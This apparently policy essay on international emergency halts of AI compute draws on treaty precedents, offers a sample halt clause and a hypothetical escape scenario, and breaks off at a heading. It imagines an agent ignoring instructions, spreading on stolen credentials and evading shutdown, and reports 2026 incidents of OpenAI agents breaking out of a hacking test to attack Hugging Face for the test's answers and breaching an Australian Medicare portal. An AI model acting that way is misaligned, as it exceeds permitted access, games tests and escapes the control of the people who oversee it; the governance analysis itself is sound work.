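In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. Under the snapback mechanism, any party to the deal can notify the Council of a significant breach. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), the Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return.

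The Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Members also cannot stall by proposing nothing, because the Council's president must submit a draft if nobody else has done so after ten days.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 8 September South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, introduced a draft resolution that would have kept the sanctions terminated, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September the draft received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as the United Nations recorded, so it failed without a veto. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief for six months also failed, according to UN News' *Resolution to avoid 'snapback' of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

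The countdown seems to have encouraged some bargaining. On 10 September the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume inspections (Security Council Report, 2025). A government that cannot extend a deadline has a reason to offer something before the deadline passes.

No independent body has to certify a breach before snapback starts. A government's complaint is enough, so governments have fought over who may complain. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to start snapback two years later. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Nearly every other Council member disagreed, and the Council took no action.

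In 2025 Russia and China argued that the three European states had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the process an abuse in a letter. At a later Council meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, China still held that resolution 2231 had ended, while Britain insisted that the three states had followed the procedure in full. The reversed default prevented anyone from blocking the decision, but Russia and China, both permanent members, deny that the Council made a decision at all.

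An AI treaty could avoid some of this by naming the certifier's office and stating exactly which steps must come first. It should also not let one government's complaint start a halt. Otherwise, the United States or China could close the other's data centres for a few days whenever it liked.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member government start the process alone, but only for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. It must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors, who can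 arrive 12 hours after the suspected state receives the request.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, follows the usual rule that an inspection happens only if enough members vote for it. It requires 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so if 22 members stay away, no inspection takes place, however good the evidence. On the chemical weapons council, 11 absences are enough to guarantee that a requested inspection goes ahead.

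Yet no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. Even with the voting rule, a government that requests an inspection must reveal some of its intelligence, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request in return.

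An automatic start does not guarantee a quick result, either. The suspected state can negotiate over access and keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after they land, which is longer than a three-day halt.

### How the United States disabled the trade judges

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between states, judges are the certifiers. Until 1995 a state that lost a case could block the ruling, because members adopted rulings by consensus. Since then they have adopted every ruling unless there is a consensus against it. Under this "reverse consensus" rule, the winner would also have to agree to reject the ruling, so adoption is practically automatic. The rule worked well for two decades, and losing governments usually complied in the end.

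But members still appoint the appeal judges by ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the appeal body had only one judge left, and it needs three to hear a case. A state that loses the first round can now block the ruling by appealing, because members cannot adopt it while the appeal is pending.

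The same tactic would work against an AI certifier. A government that lacked the votes to stop a halt might refuse for years to appoint anyone who could declare one. To prevent this, a treaty could keep certifiers in office until their successors take over, or let an appointment go through unless a large majority objects.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A trigger can also help cause the event it is meant to contain. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5 per cent move in the main index would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the markets for the day.

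Prices hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January the markets closed less than half an hour after they opened, and that evening the regulator suspended the rule. As prices approached the first limit, investors sold while they still could, which pushed prices down faster. After the pause, a further fall of just two percentage points would bring a full closure, so they rushed to sell again.

A published limit on compute might have a similar effect. A laboratory whose training run was nearing the limit could hurry to finish, or send copies of its model to a country outside the treaty. Customers who heard rumours of a halt could move their work abroad and pay more for chips there, which would encourage data centres to expand beyond the certifier's reach. A sudden event is a safer trigger than a level people can see approaching. Starting the halt soon after the first public sign of trouble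 also helps.

### Proposed triggers for AI

Most published triggers for AI concern the development of new models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Developers using more than a certain amount of training compute would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group where two of the three researchers work, adds that the treaty would need to include both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models.

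The treaty is attractive because states would not have to agree today that a pause is necessary. A government that thinks the danger is remote could sign, expecting that the institutes will never find an unacceptable risk. But deciding what is "unacceptable" takes judgement, so the institutes would have even more discretion than the IEA's secretariat has in applying its 7 per cent threshold. The paper lists the United States, Britain and Japan among the places with such institutes, but not China. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to let that network decide when Chinese laboratories must stop.

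The compute threshold is easier to measure, but it only selects models for closer inspection. Experts also disagree about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold has to fall over time. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest revising it as often as every couple of months, faster than most treaty bodies can manage.

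*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes using tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger. When a model fails, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. But small changes to the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A developer could also choose a version of the test on which its model looks harmless.

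Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests starting from results that would convince almost any policymaker and designing tests that could produce them. His example is a controlled trial of whether a model helps people without expertise to make a bioweapon. Such a trial would be much harder to dismiss than a quiz score. It could justify keeping a model off the market, but it would take too long to be useful against an AI agent that is already spreading.

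None of these proposals would halt chips that are running finished models, and the capability thresholds in the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal have the same weakness. The proposals also show a risk in relying on certifiers, because each depends on tests or audits that a rival government would have to take on trust.

### Conditions that rivals could measure

Few conditions would work as automatic triggers, because American and Chinese officials would each need to see the evidence for themselves, and neither government should be able to produce or hide it easily.

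Inspectors can measure a data centre's electricity use by putting their own meter on its supply cable, and a rival can check the readings against heat visible from satellites. The readings can provide good evidence that machines are still running after their operator claims to have switched them off. They cannot identify the program, and a government could conceal some machines by powering them with generators behind the meter.

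Copies of the same program in several countries would be stronger evidence. Investigators can compute a fingerprint of each model file, a short number that is the same for identical files and almost always different for different ones. Ireland and Malaysia could compare fingerprints without showing each other the files. But a program that altered a single number in each copy would give every copy a different fingerprint. Investigators would then have to compare the files themselves, which a laboratory would resist because the files might be its most valuable secret. A hostile government that had stolen a model could also plant copies in a rival's data centres to force a halt.

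Damage such as a blackout is hard to deny, but it comes late and may have a cause unrelated to AI. A laboratory's own report can give earlier warning, though the laboratory can easily exaggerate or suppress it.

Several conditions together are harder to fake than one. If a halt requires unauthorised copies in two countries and a failed shutdown, a government faking an emergency would have to plant copies in both countries and make the program return after an operator removes it. Inspectors with their own access to the machines would have a fair chance of noticing this. But each added condition gives the program more time and may exclude a real emergency that takes a different form. The number of false halts a condition would cause also depends on how rare real emergencies are.

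### A sample clause

The following clause illustrates one way to combine these lessons. It assumes an agency with a register of AI data centres, inspectors with access to them, and a council of 20 member states with one vote each. Its numbers are open to argument.

1. A halt begins when certifiers find that copies of an AI system are running on AI chips in at least two member states without the permission of the people who own or rent the chips, and that the system has reappeared within 24 hours of an operator shutting it down.
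2. There are three certifiers, from three different countries, and any two can make a finding. At least one of those two must rely on measurements by the agency's own inspectors. Each certifier serves a single six-year term, which continues until a successor takes office.
3. Any member state, and any operator of a registered data centre, may send the certifiers a warning. Within four hours they must give the council either a finding or a refusal with reasons.
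4. The council may stop the halt within two hours of a finding, by 15 votes. If the certifiers refuse or do not answer, the council may start a halt itself, by 12 votes.
5. If the council does not stop the halt, host states have a further six hours to shut down the AI chips at every site where investigators have found a copy, and at every registered site that rents chips to outside customers. Machines on an agreed list of essential services keep running unless a copy is found on them.
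6. The halt ends 72 hours after the finding or, if the council started it, after the council's vote. The certifiers must end it sooner if the danger has passed, and after the first 24 hours the council can end it by 11 votes. The certifiers cannot begin another halt on the same evidence. An extension needs a majority of the main host states and a majority of the other members.

Like the oil treaty, the fourth paragraph makes a refusal easier to overrule than a finding. The rule on terms of office responds to what happened at the WTO. The fifth paragraph would cost the most because it closes many sites where nobody has found anything wrong, but a narrower order would let the program rent chips elsewhere.

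### One day under the clause

Suppose the agent in the Virginia data centre escapes on a weekday in winter. All times are in Greenwich Mean Time, which is five hours ahead of Washington.

At midnight, engineers in Virginia notice that the agent is ignoring instructions, and at 00:40 they switch off its machines. At 02:30, a cloud company in Ireland finds the same agent on servers rented with stolen passwords and shuts them down. At 04:00, it appears in Malaysia. Ireland sends a warning at 04:30, so the certifiers have until 08:30 to answer.

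One certifier compares the fingerprints of files from Virginia and Ireland. A second has inspectors at the Malaysian data centre take a copy directly from the machines. The inspectors also ask the customer whose account is paying for the machines whether he started the program, and he did not. These two certifiers sign a finding at 07:30. The third suspects a badly run security test and refuses to sign, but this does not prevent the halt.

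At half past two in the morning Washington time, the American delegate calls for an immediate vote to stop the halt. Nine members vote for it, four vote against, and seven are still waiting for instructions from their capitals. She needed 15 votes, so at 09:30 the halt stands. If the clause had instead required 15 votes to start a halt, the chips would have kept running, because only four governments supported one.

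Host states now have until 15:30. Ireland and Malaysia finish by noon because their officials have been preparing since the warning. Investigators have meanwhile found a fourth set of copies in Brazil, which finishes at 14:00. The last American sites close at 15:15, and inspectors confirm from their meters that power use has dropped. For the rest of the day, investigators search the disks for stored copies. By midnight they have found one in a country outside the treaty, which the clause does not bind.

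The program kept running for fifteen and a half hours after the engineers first noticed it. Four and a half hours passed before anybody sent a warning. The certifiers then took three hours to check the evidence, the council took two, and host states took six to shut down their machines. The reversed default has dealt with diplomatic delay, but the other steps took most of the time. Host states could save two hours by starting the shutdown as soon as the certifiers signed, but some machines would then stop for an order that the council might cancel. Regular drills might save more time.

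If the third certifier turns out to be right about the security test, the other two must end the halt. If they refuse to admit their mistake, 11 governments can end it from 07:30 the next morning. The owners will have lost up to a day's work, and the draft clause has no rule on who pays for it.

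## The objection from sovereignty

In the example above, American officials closed their data centres after their delegate lost the vote. The US government rejects any arrangement under which that could happen, citing sovereignty, the principle that a state has supreme authority on its own territory and takes orders from an outside body only if it has agreed to. A fairer voting rule does not answer this objection, because those who raise it object to being outvoted under any rule.

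### The American position

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reports. He said the government would watch AI through the Department of Justice.

France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common standards on testing and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies themselves were warning that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster.

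Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He said Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He also said the technology's rapid advance was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

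Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he called AI "SI", for superintelligence. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." The phrase "anything to control" is broad enough to cover a three-day stop to remove a runaway program, although most of these statements concern regulation and the pace of development, which are different matters.

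A good argument for this position is that voters can remove a president who shuts down hospitals' computers by mistake, but they cannot remove an international certifier. The position also leaves the United States free to stop its own chips. A global halt could then be a set of national halts that governments arranged among themselves, perhaps over the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. By Epoch AI's estimates, those two governments could stop about four fifths of the world's AI compute without an international agency.

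Each government would act only on alarms it believed and was willing to admit. If the agent had escaped from an American laboratory, officials in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil would have no formal way to make the US government examine their evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat none of its members "can contain alone". Liberia's representative argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

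### China's position

Chinese officials also invoke sovereignty, but mostly against the United States. At the September meeting China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every state had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and criticised attempts to make countries take sides. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also called for better arrangements for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI. He invited more countries to join an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai that China had promoted.

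A halt order is a kind of emergency response, so a body founded through the UN would fit this position far better than the American one. Xi Jinping also asked Trump to coordinate on AI safety when they met in November, though China's official account described no specific mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

Chinese officials have been much less receptive to slowing development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-backed newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. The suspicion has some basis. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on technology exports to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The ministry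 did not reject a slowdown outright. A day later its spokesman called for prompt safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

China's distrust of American power over chips was already plain in 2025. On 31 July, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. According to the translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed, citing unnamed American AI experts, that NVIDIA had "mature" technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Fortune (2025) reports that NVIDIA denied this. Even if the regulator was wrong, a treaty that relied on sending a shutdown signal to American chips would require Beijing to accept what its own regulator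 had treated as a security risk.

### Consent, non-parties and necessity

The UN Charter partly supports the objection. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and Article 2(7) protects their domestic affairs. But Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures, so a state could not use it to resist a halt that the Security Council had ordered as an enforcement measure. The United States and China would instead use their vetoes to block the order.

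The legal objection is stronger against a new agency because, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty imposes no duties on a state without its consent.

For states that do join, the reply is that they consented in advance. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, arguing that it had to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany two years later, because the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The court denied that such a promise was a surrender of sovereignty, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". But Germany signed that treaty after losing a war, so its consent was hardly free. A country that needed imported chips might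 also feel it had little choice about signing a halt treaty.

Consent in advance also limits what the halt can do, because a legislature would be foolish to ratify a power with no bounds. An unforeseen emergency might fall outside the grounds the treaty listed.

States that never joined an AI treaty still have some duties to other states. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. By the same reasoning, a government could be breaking international law if it knew a runaway program was attacking other countries from its data centres and did nothing.

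Yet Britain also lost part of that case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Applied to a halt, the two rulings mean that Ireland could demand that a non-party stop the program and could claim compensation afterwards, but it could not send people or computer code to switch off the machines.

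A government that did so anyway might plead necessity. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for this plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped cause the danger cannot use the plea, so the United States could not use it if the program had escaped through the US government's fault.

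The commission's commentary gives the *Torrey Canyon* as an example of necessity. In 1967 this Liberian-registered tanker ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil that drifted towards Cornwall. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The tanker was already a wreck on the high seas, whereas a working data centre in another country may serve hospitals. Bombing the data centre would also be a use of force, which necessity cannot excuse.

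The International Court of Justice applied the conditions for a plea of necessity strictly in 1997, when Hungary argued that the risk of environmental damage justified abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court found the danger too uncertain and not imminent. Evidence in the first hours of an AI emergency could easily fail the same test. Even a successful plea only excuses a breach after the event, so it could not give an agency the authority to order other states to act.

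Members could try to get other states to join by refusing to sell them AI chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with states that have not joined. This would work against a small country that imports its chips, but not against the United States, where NVIDIA designs most AI chips.

### Dependence on the supplier's government

Smaller states have a different fear, that the government supplying their chips might use an international agency as cover for shutting those chips down. Suppose the United States wanted to close a Malaysian data centre that served a Chinese laboratory. Doing so openly would cause a diplomatic quarrel, but the closure would look like a public safety measure if the United States could persuade two certifiers that a dangerous program was running there.

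American law already reaches into foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It also requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

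National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission under the rule if it begins to provide such access, even if it bought its chips years earlier. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously said its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. The department now appears to claim authority over that service even when the provider is not American.

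Singapore's good relations with Washington did not keep it off the list of five. It is one of the ten countries in a US-led declaration of 15 November on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The next day the Commerce Department released the rule, which describes Singapore and the other four as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule.

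The rule makes some uses of chips depend on a foreign government's permission, but it does not switch any chips off. Foreign customers can lose access to a model more abruptly, even while all their chips still work. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. The suspension came in June 2026. Miotti, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, cites the episode to show that export controls are not enough.

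Kratsios had addressed such worries in a speech in India in February. He said that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI, and that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. That is reasonable advice for a country choosing between good imported chips and none, but it is less reassuring to an owner who needs Washington's permission to take on a new customer.

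An international rule could leave importing states better protected than they are now, provided every halt applied on the same terms in the supplier's own territory. The United States could not then close Malaysian data centres without closing its own. It has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI, so a halt covering all chips would idle far more American compute than Chinese, and American officials would have little reason to invent an emergency.

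But requiring a halt to cover every country equally makes it harder to get when it is needed. If copies of a program were running only in Malaysia and Brazil, the rule would still close thousands of machines in the United States, where nobody had found a copy. Washington would probably resist, and a false halt would cause far greater losses. The treaty could reduce this problem by closing every site with a copy, whatever country it is in, and leaving other sites open. That would give chip-importing states less protection, because the supplier's government may be best placed to decide where investigators look.

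If chips accepted a shutdown signal, the treaty could divide the cryptographic key between the agency and the host state, so that the signal worked only when both agreed. This would partly address China's complaint about the H20. But it would also let any host state block the halt by withholding its half of the key, which would remove the main advantage of direct control.

### Hospitals, companies and armed forces

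A halt applied on equal terms does not burden everyone equally. A three-day stop may delay one company's training run, which it can restart from a saved copy, while a hospital that uses an AI system to read scans may have to postpone urgent treatment. A halt can also harm people in a country with no data centres. If a Kenyan health service rents its computing from Ireland, Irish officials can shut that computing down without any decision by Kenya.

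Armed forces are the hardest case. They use AI to search satellite images and defend networks, and no defence ministry will want to lose these tools while a rival may still have them. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November would not help, because it concerns who makes the decisions, and a government could honour it fully while refusing to turn off any of its military chips.

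The obvious reply is to exempt some chips, and a halt without exemptions would kill people. But a program can survive on exempt chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten million AI chips, that 5 per cent of them are exempt, and that one copy of the program needs eight chips. The exempt chips could then hold 62,500 copies.

The treaty can lower that number by exempting particular tasks instead of whole buildings. A hospital's machines might keep running if they ran only programs on an approved list and stayed disconnected from the internet until the halt ended. Inspectors could check this in the hospital's data centre. But the restriction would rule out many services that depend on an internet connection, including those of the Kenyan health service, and the operator would have to prepare to isolate the machines long before the emergency.

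Inspectors would have no such access to military sites. The standard inspection agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar gap. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military purposes that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling submarines. Brazil opened talks in 2022 about special arrangements for such a submarine. Governments accepted this gap to get a treaty, and they would probably insist on a similar one for AI. A halt treaty could at least oblige each government to search its own military machines for the program and declare in writing that it had done so, though other governments would have to trust the declaration.

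Compensation could spread the burdens that exemptions leave in place. The simplest scheme would pay owners a fixed rate for each hour a chip stood idle. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, stopping five million chips for 72 hours would cost $720 million, which the governments and companies with the most chips could afford between them. Indirect losses, such as those of a factory that had to close because its software stopped, would be much larger and harder to prove. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded $52.4 billion in compensation. Iraq's oil revenue funded the payments, the last of which came in 2022, but after a halt there might be no guilty party to pay.

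The terms of payment matter as much as the amount. If the fund paid only for false halts, its contributors would have a reason to deny that any halt had been false. It would be better to pay for all halts except those caused by the claimant's carelessness. Governments commonly pay on similar terms during outbreaks of animal disease. In the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the British government paid farmers for slaughtered animals whether or not they were infected. A farmer who expects payment is more likely to let inspectors in, and the same should be true of a cloud company.

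Compensation could weaken a halt in two ways. Members that paid most into the fund would have another reason to vote against a halt. And if the hourly compensation rate were higher than the market rent, an operator with few customers would profit from an alarm. A rate slightly below the rent would prevent this but leave honest operators with a small loss.

### The fear that a rival will keep computing

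Trump stated the strategic objection plainly after his September summit with Xi, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A halt would require the United States to do both things he rejected, stopping its machines and letting foreigners inspect them to confirm that they have stopped.

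This objection becomes more serious the longer the halt lasts. If China secretly kept every chip running for 72 hours while American chips stood idle, it would gain three days, less than 1 per cent of a lead that Trump puts at a year or more. A secret six-month advantage could remove half the lead. If both sides obey, a short halt leaves the gap unchanged, so it gives little support to American fears of being overtaken or Chinese fears of permanent inferiority. The objection is therefore a strong reason to keep the first order short, and a reason for members to demand much better inspection before any extension.

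Cheating is also risky, because the program can use any chips the cheat keeps running. Suppose a government would gain 1 unit of advantage by leaving its machines on, but would lose 20 units if the emergency was real and the program spread to them. It does better to switch off if it thinks the chance of this is above 1 in 20. If the evidence is weaker, or the military advantage is large enough, it does better to cheat. Good evidence that both governments can check is therefore valuable even to a body that already has enough votes. The risk won't deter officials who believe they can keep the program off their own chips, and confident officials are likely to believe this.

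The two governments could also stop in steps. In the six hours that the sample clause allows, each might switch off a quarter of its covered chips every 90 minutes, continuing only after inspectors confirmed that the other had done the same. Neither side would be far ahead. But the program would keep some of its machines until the last step, and a dispute over one meter reading could stop the process with half of the chips still running.

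### The right to leave and the test of the health regulations

A right to withdraw makes it easier for governments to consent in advance, because they can leave if they come to distrust the agency. But a government could also leave during an emergency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Other governments disputed this, but North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

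A halt treaty should therefore require a full new period of notice each time a member moves to withdraw, and that period should be longer than any halt the agency can order. If halts are limited to 72 hours, even 30 days' notice would stop a member from leaving during one. A government that expected trouble from one of its own laboratories could still leave beforehand, and its data centres would then be outside the agency's reach when the trouble came.

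The American response to amendments to the International Health Regulations suggests that many governments might refuse to sign a halt agreement at all. The amendments, which WHO's members adopted in June 2024, included a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but left WHO's recommendations non-binding. Under WHO's constitution, such amendments take effect for every member that does not reject them by a deadline. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected them. They claimed that WHO would gain influence over American health policy, including the ability to order lockdowns. WHO's Director-General, Tedros, replied that it had no power to order them.

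A power merely to recommend provoked this reaction, so a power to close data centres would meet much stronger opposition. The episode is imperfect evidence, because the administration was already leaving WHO and was angry about its handling of Covid-19. The previous administration had helped to negotiate the same amendments. American consent to a halt treaty may therefore depend heavily on who is president, and a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

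The United States has accepted intrusive powers for international bodies when its rivals accepted them too. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its short-notice inspections, by 74 votes to 26. The 1998 law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. A similar clause would probably help a halt treaty through the Senate, but it would also let a president keep the data centres in Virginia running during a halt.

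## Speed against mistaken halts

A president willing to obey a halt order would still have to learn of the emergency first. In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, noticing what an agent had done, tracing it and telling those affected took longer than many international bodies take to vote. Faster voting would have made little difference in either incident, and it makes mistaken halts more likely.

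### How long people took to find out

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, more than two a minute, most of which failed. The agents got into the company's live systems on 11 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) reproduces a timeline in which they gained administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

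Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert in OpenAI's own systems led it to investigate and find stolen Hugging Face credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies shared their findings on 20 July and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. For nine days after the break-in, a council that wanted to stop the program would not have known which program it was or where it was running.

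OpenAI had an earlier chance to act on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. A faster procedure would not have prevented this mistake, because staff had much of the evidence and misjudged it.

The Australian case was slower, although the agent did much less. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days later, after reviewing its agents' past activity. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal 29 days after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister released to parliament, reports that the email reached a public inbox on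 10 September and that staff opened it about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

Neither incident called for a global halt, because OpenAI could stop its agents itself. Even so, the company took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Host states might be quicker, since closing a whole building is simpler than searching it for a particular model. A more serious emergency might also be easier to notice, because people would notice a blackout without having to read a message about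 it. But a program that tried to hide could take longer to find.

### Decision times compared

The table gives a quick and a slow example for each kind of decision rule. The examples measure somewhat different things, so they are only a rough guide.

| Rule | Quick example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council vote with veto | Same day (Kuwait, 1990) | About three months (Covid-19 ceasefire, 2020) |
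| Weighted voting | 60 days (fall in Intelsat's threshold) | About a year (Montreal Protocol adjustment) |
| Agency head acts first | 2 days (Ebola, 2026) | 5 months (Ebola, 2014) |
| Automatic trigger with reversed default | 12 hours (chemical weapons inspection) | 30 days (return of UN sanctions on Iran) |

A council with unequal votes could meet within an hour. Weighted voting looks slow in those treaties only because their drafters had no reason to hurry. Each of the other three rules has produced, or would allow, a decision within two days. By comparison, tracing the Hugging Face attack took nine days, and 84 days passed before Australia received an email.

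An hour saved has the same value at any stage. If copies of a program double every 12 hours, losing a day means four times as many copies, whether a report sits unread that day or the council spends it debating. But in the Hugging Face case, nine days passed before anyone could have called a vote. If a council had then needed 24 hours to decide, cutting that to two hours would have shortened the total by only about 9 per cent.

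A halt treaty should therefore set a deadline for companies as well as for voters. The sample clause in the section on automatic triggers allows data-centre operators to warn the certifiers but does not require it. It could require both operators and AI developers to send a warning within, say, four hours of finding that an agent has escaped their control. OpenAI's voluntary framework of September 2026 is much slower. Its deadlines are six working days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could pass on a warning in minutes, but only after a company had told its government.

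Someone also has to read the warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted staff checked the public inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond slowly to real ones, so a duty to report could make detection worse if companies reported everything that looked odd.

### When a halt is worth its cost

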